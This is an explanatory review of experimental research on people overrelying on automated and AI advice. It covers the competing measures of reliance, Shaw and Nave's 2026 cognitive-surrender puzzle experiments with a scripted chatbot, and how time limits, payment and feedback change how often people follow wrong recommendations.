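# How time pressure, payment and feedback change overreliance on automated advice

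## What counts as relying too much on automated advice, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on automated advice means accepting an automated system's recommendation when it is wrong. An adviser is any automated system that recommends an answer to a person who makes the final decision, such as a cockpit monitor, a prescribing program that raises alerts, a classifier that marks hotel reviews as fake, or a chatbot. The person can accept the recommendation or override it by giving a different answer. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right.

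Organisations often have a person make the final decision so that someone can catch the automated adviser's mistakes, but people often miss them. Researchers have tried to change this with time limits, payment for accuracy, feedback on results and other measures. People usually follow wrong advice less often when they receive payment or feedback, though they still follow some of it. A time limit more often makes no difference or leads them to follow more of it. The measured size of these effects depends on what a study counts as overreliance and which denominator it uses, and studies differ on both.

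### Errors of commission and omission

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the older term automation bias for two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong automated directive, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system failed to flag. Imperfect decision aids lead to both, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010).

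*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, measured the two together. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to hold a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six.

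Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although correct gauges were visible on the same screen. Despite these added errors, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group.

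*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found the same two effects in prescribing software in 2017. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with a control condition without support, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. If the error rate without support is the same in both kinds of case, the software should reduce errors overall when it is right more than about 60% of the time.

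Experiments with AI advisers mostly study commission errors. The adviser answers each question, so people have few chances to mistake a lack of advice for a sign that nothing is wrong. "Overreliance" in this newer work therefore nearly always means accepting a wrong answer.

### When following wrong advice is sensible

Someone who is right 70% of the time alone might have an automated adviser that is right 90% of the time. If nothing in the individual cases helps them tell good advice from bad, their best policy is to accept all of it. This gives 90% accuracy, while ignoring the advice in a random fifth of cases gives 86%. But accepting all the advice includes accepting all the wrong advice, so by the usual measure this person overrelies completely.

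In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue that judging advice case by case is worthwhile only if the adviser's errors are systematic, with a pattern that somebody could learn to spot. If the errors are random, people should always follow an adviser that is better on average than they are and never follow one that is worse. Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They likewise call it "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

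In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) think the usual count is misleading and needs replacing. They point to a contradiction in the literature. A person working with an adviser often does worse than the adviser would alone, which suggests that the person follows its advice too little. Yet when researchers look for the source of the lost accuracy, they mostly find wrong recommendations that people accepted, so they report overreliance.

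Their alternative begins with a reliance level, the probability that a person goes with the adviser when the two disagree:

γ = Pr(final answer = adviser's answer, given that adviser's answer ≠ person's own answer)

A person overrelies, in this sense, only if γ is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information. Guo and colleagues split the shortfall in payoff, R − B, into two parts. R is the payoff of someone who always makes the best choice between the two answers, and B is the payoff the person actually gets. Rᵐ lies between them and is the payoff of someone who follows the adviser as often as the person does but picks the best occasions for it. R − Rᵐ is reliance loss, which comes from following the adviser too often or too seldom. Rᵐ − B is discrimination loss, which comes from following the adviser on the wrong occasions. Discrimination here means the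 ability to tell right advice from wrong, as distinct from a general readiness to accept or reject it.

A person who always follows the adviser that is right 90% of the time has neither kind of loss. Measuring these losses seems to give a better account of what a person ought to do, but researchers need the person's own answer to every case and a model of what an ideal chooser could have known. Most experiments report the number of wrong recommendations people accepted, which is usable as long as nobody treats it as a measure of foolishness.

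### Asking for an answer before or after the advice

In an advice-first design, people see the recommendation before they answer, while in an answer-first design they commit to an answer, see the recommendation, and may then revise their answer. Psychologists had long used the answer-first design, which they called the judge-advisor system, to study advice between people.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. People judge only about 55% of such reviews correctly without help. For each review, workers gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw the verdict of an automated adviser, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The adviser was wrong on half of the 24 reviews.

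Only a study that records people's answers both before and after they see the advice can show that someone abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Suppose an adviser wrongly clears a patient and the physician then misses the cancer. A study that gives the advice first records only that the physician's wrong answer matched the wrong advice, so it can't show whether the physician would have diagnosed the cancer unaided. A control group with no adviser helps somewhat, because it shows how often people get such cases wrong alone. But it gives only a group average, and can't identify the cases in which advice changed a particular person's mind.

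In the answer-first design, people have already worked through a case when they see the advice. They approach it differently from people who see it at once, so behaviour in these studies may not carry over to software that shows its recommendation immediately. Shaw and Nave instead let people choose whether to consult a chatbot on each question. This is closer to ordinary use, but it makes overreliance harder to measure because people sometimes never see the wrong advice available to them.

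### The main measures

The follow rate is the share of recommendations that a person adopts. It means little unless a study reports it separately for right and wrong advice. Someone who rejects all advice has a follow rate of zero on wrong advice without having learned anything about the adviser. If a warning label lowers the follow rate from 90% to 70% on right advice and from 60% to 40% on wrong advice, it has made people more sceptical, but there is no sign that they are better at telling right advice from wrong.

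The accuracy gap is a person's accuracy when the advice is right minus their accuracy when it is wrong. A person who ignores the adviser has a gap of about zero, and one who always follows it has a gap of 100 points. The gap measures how much a person's accuracy depends on the adviser's, but not whether that dependence helps or harms. Suppose people are 80% accurate with right advice and 40% accurate with wrong advice, a gap of 40 points. If they would score 60% alone, right advice raises their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowers it by 20. If they would score 45% alone, right advice raises it by 35 points and wrong advice lowers it by only 5.

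Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that use the person's first answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong:

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

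RSR = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They exclude cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the person then relied on the adviser or on themselves.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 200 people judging hotel reviews. In the group that saw only the adviser's verdict, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. These people accepted right advice in fewer than a third of the cases where their own first answer was wrong, and gave up about 28% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it, a small change that doesn't show how often the advice changed their answers.

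| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Needs a first answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate on wrong advice | Wrong recommendations adopted | All wrong-advice cases, or only those in which the person consulted the adviser | No |
| Accuracy gap | Accuracy with right advice minus accuracy with wrong advice | All cases of each kind | No |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | Cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | Yes |
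| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice | Cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | Yes |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two other measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the adviser's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the adviser's answer. Neither depends on whether the advice was right, so a rise in either could be good or bad.

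Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Twenty used an answer-first design and four used an advice-first design; some used both. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final answer. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two took a "dominance" view and assessed whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.

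These views classify even some simple cases differently. Suppose a person answers wrongly, sees the adviser give the same wrong answer, and sticks with it. This is overreliance on the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" on the dominance view, while Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out. If the person instead sees right advice and switches to it, most people would call that using an adviser properly, but on the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance". The review is also inconsistent. Its main text defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, while its appendix counts right first answers that turned wrong because of the advice, as a share of all initial disagreements.

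*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) shows why it matters to report results for right and wrong advice separately. Adding written explanations to the advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

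### One person, several percentages

Suppose a person faces 20 questions on which the adviser is wrong. The person consults the adviser on 12 of them and follows its advice on 9 of those 12.

The follow rate on wrong advice is 9 out of 12, or 75%, if the study counts only the cases in which the person consulted the adviser. This rate measures how often people follow wrong advice they have seen. If the study counts all cases, the rate is 9 out of 20, or 45%, and measures how often wrong advice becomes the person's answer.

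Suppose the person would have got 5 of those 9 questions wrong without the advice. Following it then lost them 4 correct answers, or 20% of the 20 questions. An answer-first study could also measure relative self-reliance. If the person was initially right on the 3 questions where they consulted the adviser and rejected its advice, they kept 3 right answers and gave up 4, which gives 43%. The same results could therefore be reported as 75%, 45%, 43% or 20%.

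When people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They consulted it on 52.8% of the questions for which its answer was wrong, so they followed the wrong answer on about 42% of those questions. The 79.8% figure also comes from a selected set of cases, because people chose when to consult the chatbot and presumably did so more often when they were stuck.

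The mix of correct and incorrect advice also affects the results. The classifier that Schemmer and colleagues used was right 86% of the time on ordinary test data, but they picked reviews so that it would be wrong on half. This provides enough errors to study, but it also means that someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 50% in the experiment and about 86% outside it. Percentages from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly. It is safer to compare two conditions of the same study, such as with and without payment, where the task, the adviser and the denominator stay the same.

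### A simple account of when checking pays

Time limits, payment and feedback can all be put into one small calculation, simplified from a framework that Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, borrowed from behavioural economics. Let b be the payment for a correct answer and q the chance, as the person believes it, that the adviser is right. Accepting the advice unchecked then earns bq on average. Let v be the chance of being right after checking, and c the cost of the effort, expressed in money. Checking earns bv − c. So checking pays when

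b × (v − q) > c

If b is 20 cents and v is 0.90, a person who believes the adviser is right 85% of the time expects to gain 20 × 0.05, or 1 cent, by checking. A person who believes it is right half the time expects to gain 20 × 0.40, or 8 cents. An online worker might well be willing to spend a minute reading carefully for 8 cents but not for 1 cent.

Payment raises b. Doubling b to 40 cents doubles both gains, but 2 cents is still little reason to read carefully. If a study also fines wrong answers, b is the difference in pay between a right answer and a wrong one. Haduong and Smith paid 50 cents for a correct answer and, in one condition, deducted 80 cents for an incorrect one, so b in that condition was 130 cents per review.

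A time limit lowers v or raises c. If hurrying lowers v from 0.90 to 0.80, someone who puts the adviser's accuracy at 0.85 now loses a cent by checking, even before counting effort. Feedback can correct q in either direction. Someone who believes the adviser's accuracy is 0.85 has reason to check more after learning that it is 0.50. If they had underestimated the adviser instead, they would have reason to check less, and would then accept more of its errors but probably get more answers right overall.

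The inequality also implies that payment cannot make checking worthwhile, whatever the value of b, if v is no higher than q. This may be the case for a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong.

This model is a simplification, not an established law. It treats checking as all or nothing and gives the adviser a single reliability, although people may trust it on one question and doubt it on the next. It also assumes that people weigh the options at all. It is hard to tell whether the model explains the behavior of Skitka's students. They believed the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they knew that the gauges never erred. They could check a directive by looking at another part of the screen, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. They took part for course credit, so b may have been close to zero, and even a glance may have taken too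 much effort while they were busy with the joystick. Alternatively, they may not have weighed the options at all.

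## What did the 2026 "cognitive surrender" experiments find?

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, tested a time limit in one experiment and payment combined with feedback in another, using the same puzzles and chatbot. Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, is dated 11 January 2026 and covers three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each one person's attempt at one puzzle. In November 2026, the Wharton School's page *Steven Shaw* still listed the paper without a journal, and the abstract there gave the same results.

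People who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer usually followed it. A 30-second limit per puzzle hardly changed how often they did so. Paying them and giving them feedback cut the rate from 80% to about 58%.

### Seven puzzles and a chatbot with hidden instructions

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick published in 2005. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but many people immediately think of 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20.

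All seven puzzles have a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes a little more thought. Many people have already seen the bat-and-ball puzzle, so Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles from earlier work by Manfredi and Nave. Participants typed their answers instead of choosing from a list.

Shaw and Nave gave participants a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, alongside the puzzles. Participants could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it. They could also chat about unrelated subjects such as Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards, as Shaw explained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). But if they asked about the puzzle on the screen, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The choice was random for each puzzle, and nobody told participants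 that the chatbot would be wrong about half the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have overtaken it, but that matters little here because the instructions fixed its answers.

### The three-system theory

Psychologists often divide thinking into two kinds, which Daniel Kahneman made famous as System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and produces the 10-cent answer. System 2 is slow and effortful, and may notice that the prices don't add up. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the brain.

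Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using AI. In cognitive offloading, people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about the whole, as they might with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they stop reasoning and take the AI's answer. Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase surrender, because it leaves less time for deliberate reasoning (System 2), and expected payment with feedback to reduce it.

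These predictions also follow from the simple account of when checking is worth the effort, so they don't require a third system. Shaw and Nave propose a way to tell surrender from an ordinary rule of thumb such as "the AI is usually right". If people defer because they think the AI is accurate, they should defer less once feedback exposes its errors. In the third experiment they deferred much less, so at least part of their deference seems to come from such a rule of thumb.

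### Study 1: with and without the chatbot

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory; 121 had no chatbot and 238 could consult one. Those with a chatbot used it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The last two figures include puzzles where people didn't consult it.

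Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. At the end, they rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without the chatbot. Confidence did not reliably fall when people got wrong advice on more puzzles. Nave told The Capitol Forum that the two main findings were this extra confidence and the fact that wrong advice left people worse off than having no AI.

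Over all the puzzles, though, people did better with the chatbot than without it, averaging about 51% correct even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Right advice raised their accuracy by 25.2 points, while wrong advice lowered it by only 14.3. If people responded the same way to a chatbot with a different error rate, it would raise their average score on these puzzles as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Some of their extra confidence was therefore justified, but confidence rose by 12 points and accuracy by only about 5.

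### How many right answers did the wrong advice cost?

Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that it was "pretty shocking" how readily people surrendered, but the 79.8% is less shocking because many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer without it. Someone who thinks of 10 cents, asks the chatbot, sees 10 cents and types it in counts as having followed wrong advice, although the advice changed nothing. Shaw and Nave did not record people's first answers, so they can't identify these cases.

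Comparison with the group without a chatbot gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers people lost by following wrong advice. Suppose that having the chatbot changes people's accuracy only on puzzles where they consult it. Then the whole 14.3-point fall must come from the 52.8% of puzzles on which they consulted it when it was set to be wrong. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives a fall of about 27 points on those puzzles. So for every 100 wrong answers that people saw, they followed about 80 and lost about 27 correct answers as a result. They would have got the other 53 or so wrong without the chatbot.

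The figures give little evidence that people consulted the chatbot mainly when they were stuck. They imply that people solved about 45% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right but they did not consult it, almost exactly the rate for people who had no chatbot. If they had saved it for the puzzles they couldn't do, they should have solved more of the rest. Perhaps they seldom knew which puzzles they couldn't do, since the wrong answers feel right.

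### Study 2: thirty seconds per puzzle

The second experiment had 485 people, most of them online. They all had access to the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was randomly placed and measured how well they did alone. About half had a 30-second countdown on every puzzle.

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6% on the one they did alone and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). The rate at which they followed right advice fell from 80.3% to 67.4%, but the test for a change in how selectively they followed advice was inconclusive (p = 0.10).

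Shaw and Nave also looked separately at frequent users, the 315 people who consulted the chatbot at least twice. Under the time limit, these people's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% with right advice and from 20.4% to 12.1% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice was almost the same without the limit (59.6 points) as with it (59.2), so their accuracy depended on the chatbot about as much in both conditions. With right advice, frequent users under the limit still did far better than people who had unlimited time and no chatbot.

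Timeouts make these results harder to interpret because Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out. Thirty seconds is not long to read a puzzle, put it to a chatbot, read the reply and type an answer, so some of the lost accuracy probably reflects unfinished answers rather than worse thinking. Timeouts may also explain why people seemed to follow correct advice less often, since anyone who read the right answer but didn't enter it in time got no credit. Shaw and Nave do not report in the main paper how many puzzles timed out. Researchers have also tried other time limits.

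### Study 3: payment and feedback together

In the third experiment, 450 people worked online and again did one puzzle alone. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other group got no bonuses or feedback.

Payment with feedback more than doubled the rate at which people overrode wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, 92.2% instead of 87.6%. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice therefore grew from about 8 points to about 35. This is good evidence that they got better at telling right advice from wrong, because general suspicion of the chatbot would have made them follow less of both.

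| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy without the chatbot | Frequent users' accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% | not reported |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% | 59.6 points |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% | 59.2 points |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% | 50.4 points |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% | 44.2 points |

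*The follow rates cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.*

The gap between frequent users' accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice shrank from about 50 points to about 44, much less than the change in overrides might suggest. Their accuracy rose from 26.8% to 40.6% with wrong advice, but it also rose from 77.2% to 84.8% with right advice. Part of the remaining gap comes from people making better use of right advice, so a wide gap is not in itself a failure here.

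The comparison between frequent users is also weaker than it looks. Payment and feedback were randomly assigned, but participants chose how often to consult the chatbot, so payment or feedback may have changed which participants consulted it twice. Across all participants, the gap was 37.8 points without payment and feedback and 35.5 with them.

The results are more worrying when each group is compared with its own performance working alone. People who received payment and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% when its advice was wrong, a loss of 18.7 points. The others fell from 42.4% to 30.7%, a loss of 11.7 points. The first group may have lost more because it had more right answers to lose. But each person did only one puzzle alone, and the 7-point difference between the losses could easily be due to chance.

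Shaw and Nave cannot tell whether the payment or the feedback caused the change in overreliance, because nobody received one without the other. Separating their effects would take two more groups, one with payment alone and one with feedback alone.

The feedback could have taught people that the chatbot made mistakes, or that the obvious answer to this sort of puzzle is usually wrong. The second lesson would help even people who never used the chatbot. Among people who consulted it once or never, payment with feedback raised accuracy from 44.7% to 64.6%, which suggests that they learned this lesson, though payment may also have made them try harder. Either way, some of the extra overrides probably came from people who had become better at the puzzles rather than warier of the chatbot. The feedback was also quicker and clearer than most people get at work.

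### Sorting the responses to wrong advice

Shaw and Nave then pooled the trials from all three experiments, along with an extra online sample of 81 people. They classified each trial in which someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They called it surrender if the person followed the answer, cognitive offloading if the person overrode it and was right, and a failed override if the person overrode it and was still wrong.

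| | Surrender | Overrode and was right | Overrode and was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials with consulted wrong advice | 73.2% | 19.7% | 7.1% |
| With payment and feedback | 57.9% | 37.1% | about 5% |
| With the 30-second limit | about 80% | 6.2% | 13.8% |

"Successful correction" describes the second category better than "offloading" does, because someone who rejects the chatbot's answer and works out the right one has not offloaded anything.

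Payment with feedback multiplied the odds of surrender versus successful correction by 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.93). The time limit multiplied those odds by 3.19 (1.03 to 9.88), but this interval is so wide that the true effect of hurrying people could be tiny or very large.

The odds also rose mostly because more overrides failed, rather than because people deferred more. Under the time limit, successful corrections fell by about 12 points, while failed overrides rose by about 8 and surrender by only about 4. Hurried people rejected wrong advice nearly as often as others did, but they usually replaced it with another wrong answer. This fits the second experiment, in which the limit barely changed how often people followed wrong advice.

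The 80% in the table is higher than the 72.3% follow rate that Shaw and Nave report for the same condition. They may have excluded timeouts from the classification, which would explain the difference.

### Trust, enjoyment of thinking and fluid intelligence

After the puzzles, people answered short questionnaires about their trust in AI and their need for cognition, which is psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

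Trust had the most consistent link with following wrong advice. In the pooled data, a person one standard deviation higher in trust had 4.36 times the odds of surrender rather than successful correction. People with higher need for cognition or fluid intelligence were less likely to surrender, with corresponding odds ratios of 0.46 and 0.37.

The results are less consistent in the separate experiments. In the first, people who enjoyed thinking consulted the chatbot less, but those who did consult it were not reliably better at resisting its answer. In the second, trust strongly predicted whether people followed the chatbot, but need for cognition and fluid intelligence did not.

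These results don't show that trust causes surrender, because people filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, and relying on the chatbot may have led them to report more trust. The result for fluid intelligence doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in people's general willingness to defer. People who are good at reasoning are more likely to know the right answer, so they will more often notice a wrong one.

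### Did people surrender, and was it a mistake?

In the first experiment, someone who copied every chatbot answer would have scored about 50% on average, slightly more than the 45.8% that people scored alone. With payment and feedback, people scored 64.2% alone, so copying every answer would have lowered their average accuracy.

Participants could not have known these odds when they started. They saw what looked like ordinary ChatGPT and had some reason to expect it to handle a short puzzle, so the hidden errors may have made their trust look worse than it was. Shaw and Nave do not treat surrender as a mistake in itself, and Nave told The Capitol Forum that when the AI is right "it makes sense to surrender to it".

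On the other hand, the puzzles are unusually easy to check. Nobody needs special knowledge to see that $1.10 and 10 cents make $1.20. Shaw stressed this on the same call, and it is the best reason to think that people were careless. But it also means the puzzles are a poor model for questions people can't check, where trusting a better-informed adviser may be the only sensible option.

The experiments provide much less evidence about what people were thinking. "Surrender" implies minimal scrutiny, but Shaw and Nave measured only whether the final answer matched the chatbot's. Someone whose answer matched could have copied it without reading, already settled on the tempting answer, or checked the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. Chat logs and response times might help distinguish these cases. Shaw and Nave planned to analyse response times, but the main paper gives no results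 for them.

Some later papers overlook this limit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes surrender as letting an AI's answer override one's own judgment, although the experiments did not record participants' own judgments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students spent less time on maths problems and retained less once they had generative AI, and calls this pattern "the behavioral signature of that surrender". Copying answers would produce this pattern, but so might practising less for some other reason.

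The experiments have had little public scrutiny from other researchers. Sciety, a website that gathers reviews of preprints, listed no reviews or discussion of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* in May 2026. Shaw and Nave found the same pattern in each of their samples, but they always used the same seven puzzles.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026) reports a related series of experiments, but not a replication. People were asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them. In one condition, they could also consult an AI. Those who could consult it were less willing to say they didn't know, even when its advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. The AI was almost always wrong, so the experiments don't show whether people would behave the same way with one that is usually right.

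## Does a time limit make people defer less or more?

A 30-second limit hardly changed how often people followed Shaw and Nave's chatbot when it was wrong. In other experiments, time limits made people follow wrong advice more often or, in fewer cases, less often. Much of the disagreement seems to come from when the advice arrives and which part of the decision the limit shortens. People who see the advice first and then have to hurry tend to accept more wrong answers, while people who answer first and then have little time to consider the advice tend to keep their answer.

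### Why haste could work either way

Checking advice takes time, so someone who runs out of time may accept advice they would otherwise have rejected. In one version of this, which psychologists call anchoring, people start from the first answer they see, adjust away from it with some effort, and stop when they reach something plausible. If they are in a hurry, they stop sooner and end up closer to that first answer.

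Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring with a formula. Leaving out any leaning the person had beforehand, it is:

final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the advice)^β

A rational person gives the evidence and the advice their proper weight, so α and β are both 1. An anchored person gives the advice too much weight, so β is above 1. Suppose someone is predicting whether a student will pass a course. The student's record makes a pass three times as likely as a fail, but the adviser predicts a fail, and its track record makes a fail twice as likely as a pass. With proper weights, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of a pass, so the person should override the adviser. If β is 2, the advice counts as 4 to 1 in favour of a fail, and the person follows it. Haste could also lower α, because a person who has only skimmed the student's record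 can't give it much weight. If α is 0.5 and β is 1, the evidence counts as only about 1.7 to 1 in favour of a pass, and the person again follows the advice.

The opposite prediction is that time pressure makes people defer less, because considering advice also takes effort. Someone who has already answered has to read the recommendation, compare it with their own reasoning and decide which is wrong. Without time for that, the easiest option is to keep their original answer. They would then reject more wrong advice, but also more correct advice.

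These predictions are compatible if hurried people stay near the answer they started from, which is the adviser's when they see the advice first and their own when they answer first. This idea fits much of the evidence, but not all of it.

### Alien patients and two clocks

The most detailed test is in Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules, such as giving tranquillisers for the combination of migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Participants needed no outside knowledge, but finding an answer could take several steps because they had to work out some symptoms from others. Each alien had two correct medicines. The one that treated more symptoms earned a full point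 and the other half a point.

The automated adviser recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a short reason. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that people gave as their own answer. This is broader than the usual definition, since it includes accepting a medicine that works but isn't the best. A second-best medicine is also easy to accept, because a quick check confirms that it is correct.

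Participants under time pressure saw two clocks. One counted down the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned orange, then red, and then showed negative numbers, but participants could still answer. In the answer-first condition, a new 20-second clock started when the advice appeared.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks throughout or without them.

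| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Random mix of all three | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

*Each cell gives the average without clocks, then with them.*

Time limits raised overreliance by 18 points in the advice-first condition, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Overreliance rose by 8 points in the answer-first condition and fell by 6 points in the mixed condition, but neither change is much larger than its margin of error. So only one of the three conditions gives evidence that hurrying increases overreliance.

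Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points in that condition, but accuracy fell by only 3. The adviser's answer was second-best or wrong on just 40% of puzzles, so the rise affected about 7% of all puzzles, and some of those answers still earned half a point. Even if people would otherwise have found the best medicine every time, the extra overreliance would have lowered accuracy by only about 5 percentage points.

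The adviser also helped hurried people avoid mistakes. Without it, time limits lowered their accuracy from 0.66 to 0.51, well below the adviser's 0.70. People who know they do badly in a hurry have good reason to follow such an adviser more often.

People who saw the advice first also worked faster, taking 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, so they could treat about 29 aliens in a session rather than 16. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which studies emergency medicine, concludes from this that showing advice first may give the better balance of speed and accuracy when time is short. That seems right if delays do more harm than errors, but less so if the person is there to catch the adviser's rare errors.

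Under time pressure, the effect of seeing advice first also differed between people. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups by how much they overrelied, and compared how the groups did in the mixed condition under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the heavier overreliers scored 55% when they saw advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other group did about as well either way, and was faster with advice first. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating before anyone designs software based on it.

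### Habits that outlast the clock

Swaroop and colleagues had first tried having each of 159 people work both with and without the clocks, in alternating five-minute blocks. When the advice came first, overreliance rose only from 0.51 without the clocks to 0.56 with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

The alternation may explain why the difference was so small. People who began without clocks worked more slowly in that block than in their next block without clocks. In between, they had spent five minutes under pressure, and they kept up the faster pace afterward. People who began with clocks had always been hurried before they did the puzzles without them. The comparison was therefore mostly between people under pressure and people who had recently been under pressure.

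Swaroop and colleagues think people had learned a quick way of doing the task and stuck with it, even though it made them somewhat less accurate. If so, experiments that time the same people in some blocks but not others may underestimate the effect of a time limit. At work, a busy morning might also affect how carefully somebody checks advice in a quiet afternoon. But the experiment lasted only 20 minutes, so it can't show how long the habit would persist.

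### Less time to look, or less time to reconsider

In an answer-first design, a time limit can apply before the first answer or after the advice appears. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied these two limits separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. In a spatial reasoning task and a count estimation task, participants answered alone, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

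Shortening the time before the first answer had different effects in the two tasks, but shortening the time to weigh the suggestion usually made people less likely to follow it. People tended to keep their first answers, which fits the second prediction. This result covers suggestions in general, though, not only wrong ones.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only the time before the first answer. They showed 129 participants pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again without seeing the faces. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

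People changed their verdict on 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view. The system also improved their accuracy slightly more after the shorter view, from about 63% to 78%, compared with about 68% to 80% after the longer one.

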